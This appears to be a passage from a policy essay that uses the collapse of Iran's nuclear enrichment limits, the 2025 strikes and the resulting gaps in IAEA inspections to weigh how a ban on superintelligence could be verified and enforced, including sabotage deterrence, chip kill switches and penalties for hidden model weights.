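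After a ceasefire in April, the two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. According to the full text in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons. The two sides would agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, at a minimum diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, and would discuss future enrichment later. In the meantime, Iran would maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program". But inspectors hadn't seen the main plants for a year, so nobody outside Iran could tell whether it was doing so.

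Dilution would have helped considerably but not solved the problem. Mixing the 60% stock with natural uranium to bring it down to 3.67% would produce about 8.8 tonnes. Making one bomb's worth of material from it would take about 1,920 SWU instead of 62. But 8.8 tonnes is about 12 times the amount needed for a bomb, and far more than the 300 kilograms of gas that the 2015 deal allowed. Davenport (2026) writes in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump still seemed to want the diluted uranium sent abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Trump had also suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, but Iran wanted a shorter suspension.

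The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships. The United States resumed strikes on 7 July, and Trump soon announced he was restoring the naval blockade. Neither side formally declared the memorandum void, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal.

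By late November the talks had stalled over the stockpile. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate it and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but refused to send it abroad (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)). On 5 December Araghchi said the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, an Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and promised to break the American blockade.

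### Whether the limit failed or a party abandoned it

Supporters of the 2015 deal argue that the limit worked until the United States left. Iran kept to the limit while it was getting the sanctions relief it had negotiated, and for a year after that relief ended. Inspectors reported the later breaches, so other governments had the warning that negotiators had wanted. Those governments also had plenty of time to act, because almost six years passed between the first breach and the strikes. They spent much of that time on sanctions and failed talks.

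This explanation fits the timing well, but it treats the American withdrawal as unrelated to the deal's terms. Trump said he objected to the deal's expiry dates. Even if everyone had complied, Iran's breakout time would have begun to shrink in 2026. The deal had also let Iran keep testing advanced centrifuges, which helps explain how it raised enrichment from 3.67% to 60% in less than two years once it decided to.

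Amano's confirmation covered only Iran's commitments under the deal, not everything Iran had done before. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, point out that the agency paused its investigation of Iran's secret nuclear work while the deal was in effect and began a major new one in 2019. That investigation concerned four places where Iran had carried out nuclear work or kept material without declaring it. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that the agency found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

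Critics of the deal blame it for letting Iran keep enriching, which they say allowed Iran to preserve its skills and machines and then advance when it suited the government. The speed of Iran's later steps supports them. However, Iran had those skills before the deal, when it had already enriched uranium to 20% and installed about 19,500 centrifuges. It had also suspended enrichment for a time after 2003 but refused to give it up permanently. The critics' account also doesn't easily explain Iran's hesitation. Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal, spent another eighteen months at about 4.5%, and then went no higher than 60%, even when it was about a week from having enough material for a bomb. It may have been waiting for a safer moment, or it may have wanted bargaining power more than a weapon.

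The American withdrawal seems to better explain why the limit failed when it did, and the permission to enrich partly explains how quickly Iran moved afterwards. The second point is more worrying for AI because if a treaty permitted human-level systems and then collapsed, every party would already have the most useful tool for building superintelligence.

### What the bombing destroyed and what it hid

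The strikes of June 2025 severely damaged Iran's known plants. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left Iran with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) adds that satellite images show the destruction of plants that turned uranium into gas and metal. Iran would need both kinds of plant for a large arsenal.

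After the bombing, the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. Until the day of the attack, it could estimate the stock of uranium enriched to 60% to a tenth of a kilogram, and it had verified all but eight kilograms itself. In 2026 it was still giving its estimate for 13 June 2025 because it had no later one. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA, which aims to check such material monthly, had lost track of this stock for a year and a half.

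The next table shows how much inspectors could check at each stage. They had lost part of their access four years before the bombing.

| What inspectors want to check | 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants and the stock | Regular inspections | Regular inspections | No access |
| Workshops that make centrifuges | Monitored | No access | No access |
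| Possible undeclared sites | Visits at short notice | No visits under the Additional Protocol | No visits under the Additional Protocol |
| Undamaged reactors and laboratories | Regular inspections | Regular inspections | Some inspections, but only at Bushehr in the quarter before November 2026 |

The missing stock is small enough to hide. As solid uranium hexafluoride it would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, although operators would have to split it among many containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Before the 2026 war, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored it, but couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,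 its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names another tunnel complex, at Pickaxe Mountain, as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme.

Iran would need only one cascade of centrifuges to enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade. Enriching 49 kilograms, enough for one bomb, takes about 62 SWU, and a cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges can do about 912 SWU a year. If one cascade survived, or Iran built one in secret, it could produce enough material for a bomb in about 25 days and process the whole stock, enough for nine bombs, in seven and a half months. A bombing campaign that destroyed 99% of 22,000 centrifuges would leave 220, enough for one cascade. These figures assume that Iran can recover the uranium and enrich it somewhere undetected, and neither is certain.

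Iran also has a reason not to tell inspectors where the uranium is, since its enemies might use the information to bomb the uranium. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran's legal duty to cooperate didn't depend on the threats ending. He is right about the law, but his answer gives Iran no practical reason to reveal the location.

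Force therefore probably made it much harder for Iran to build many bombs, but left other countries less sure whether it could build a few. Using force may still have been worthwhile if Iran was about to build a weapon, although the IAEA had no evidence of that. Its serious drawback as a way to enforce an enrichment limit is that nobody can now tell whether Iran is complying.

### Sabotage as a deterrent to superintelligence

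In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose something similar for AI. They expect a country to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none should make such a bid. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they suggest making clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, and building data centres away from cities.

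The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time. Suppose a government would gain B from a successful project and lose C if others sabotaged it, and q is the chance that they notice and stop it. The government has no reason to go ahead if:

qC > (1 − q)B, or q > B / (B + C)

If a government thinks superintelligence is worth ten times as much as the data centres it might lose, rivals need a better than 91% chance of stopping the project to deter it. They could threaten something worse, such as war, but a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would also be disastrous for them.

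A 91% chance looks hard to achieve. Rehman doubted that rivals would know when an AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic just to estimate how much faster the company's research had become. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to keep governments informed. Spies might well notice a huge new data centre or a large increase in spending, but they would find it much harder to notice that researchers had begun using a better method on chips the company already had.

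Speed makes this worse, because if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took ten months, a response as slow as the one to Iran would come years too late. Rivals could act earlier by treating any training run above a compute cap as grounds for sabotage, but they would then need the kind of agreed limit and inspections that a treaty would provide.

Iran's experience also suggests that sabotage can provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and kept expanding. The attacks of 2020 and 2021 preceded its moves to 20% and 60% enrichment. An AI company that survived a cyberattack might likewise hide its work and move its chips underground, making them harder for inspectors to find.

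Bombing is even less plausible between the United States and China, the leading AI powers, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran had none. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test and decided against it, even though China couldn't yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war.

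A switch built into the chips would be less dangerous. Under Plan A, the scheme Scott Alexander defends, either government could eventually halt the chips remotely. During a dispute, inspectors could stay in the building while the chips were off, and governments could turn the chips back on if the suspicion proved wrong. A government preparing to break the treaty would try to disable the switch first, so inspectors would have to check it regularly and treat any interference as a violation.

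### Who would enforce a ban against the leading powers

Five of the six countries that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran had nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The sixth was Germany. The six limited a country much weaker than most of them and gave up no weapons of their own. A ban on superintelligence would mainly restrict the United States and China, the two countries best able to enforce it.

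When Iran broke the limits in its nuclear deal, other governments could restore sanctions through a procedure that no member of the Security Council could veto. But when the United States left the deal, no one could make it return, and European governments could only try to keep the deal going without it. Either leading power could leave an AI agreement in the same way, and could veto any Security Council resolution against it.

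Each country would have to enforce the ban on the other. The traditional method in arms control is reciprocity, where a country that catches its rival cheating stops observing the limits too. Iran used similar language in July 2026, when it promised "commitment for commitment". Reciprocity can work for missiles, because having a few more than a rival rarely gives a country a decisive advantage. With superintelligence, it would restart the race the ban was meant to prevent, with the country that cheated already ahead.

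Milder penalties might be more useful. The United States could cut off chips, and China could cut off the rare earth metals it refines for much of the world. Among smaller countries, the Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying or servicing its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could restrict exports from TSMC's factories. But both depend on American protection, so they are more likely to help enforce a limit against China than against the United States.

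Enforcement against private companies is much easier. Governments can inspect their own developers, prosecute executives and seize chips without risking a war. If the main danger is a reckless company, national laws might be enough once both governments support the ban. Those laws would do little to stop a government that decided to build superintelligence itself or quietly let a favoured company do so.

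### What governments could undo after a violation

A new deal could in principle make Iran give up its enriched uranium and surplus centrifuges, as the 2015 deal did, but the gap in the IAEA's records would make this harder. Inspectors would have to reconstruct what had happened to the uranium since June 2025, and they might never be able to rule out that Iran had kept a few containers.

Governments could take away a country's AI chips but not be sure of recovering every copy of a model trained on them. If a country trained a model above the permitted level and then agreed under pressure to rejoin the treaty, it could hand over the chips and delete every declared copy of the weights, but keep the model on one hidden drive. Iran's missing uranium is a more limited threat, because it is enough for only about ten bombs and can't be copied.

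Removing chips would still be worthwhile. Someone with a forbidden model and few chips could run only a few copies, or run them slowly, much as Iran's uranium is of limited use in a bomb programme without working centrifuges. The protection would weaken as chips and methods improved, and inspectors would have to look for large undeclared clusters indefinitely.

The treaty's strongest penalties would therefore have to apply before a forbidden training run finished, when stopping the chips could still prevent the model from being built. Inspectors might have weeks or months to act against a long run at a known site. They would not have that chance if somebody copied the weights of a permitted human-level model and improved it on a small hidden cluster.
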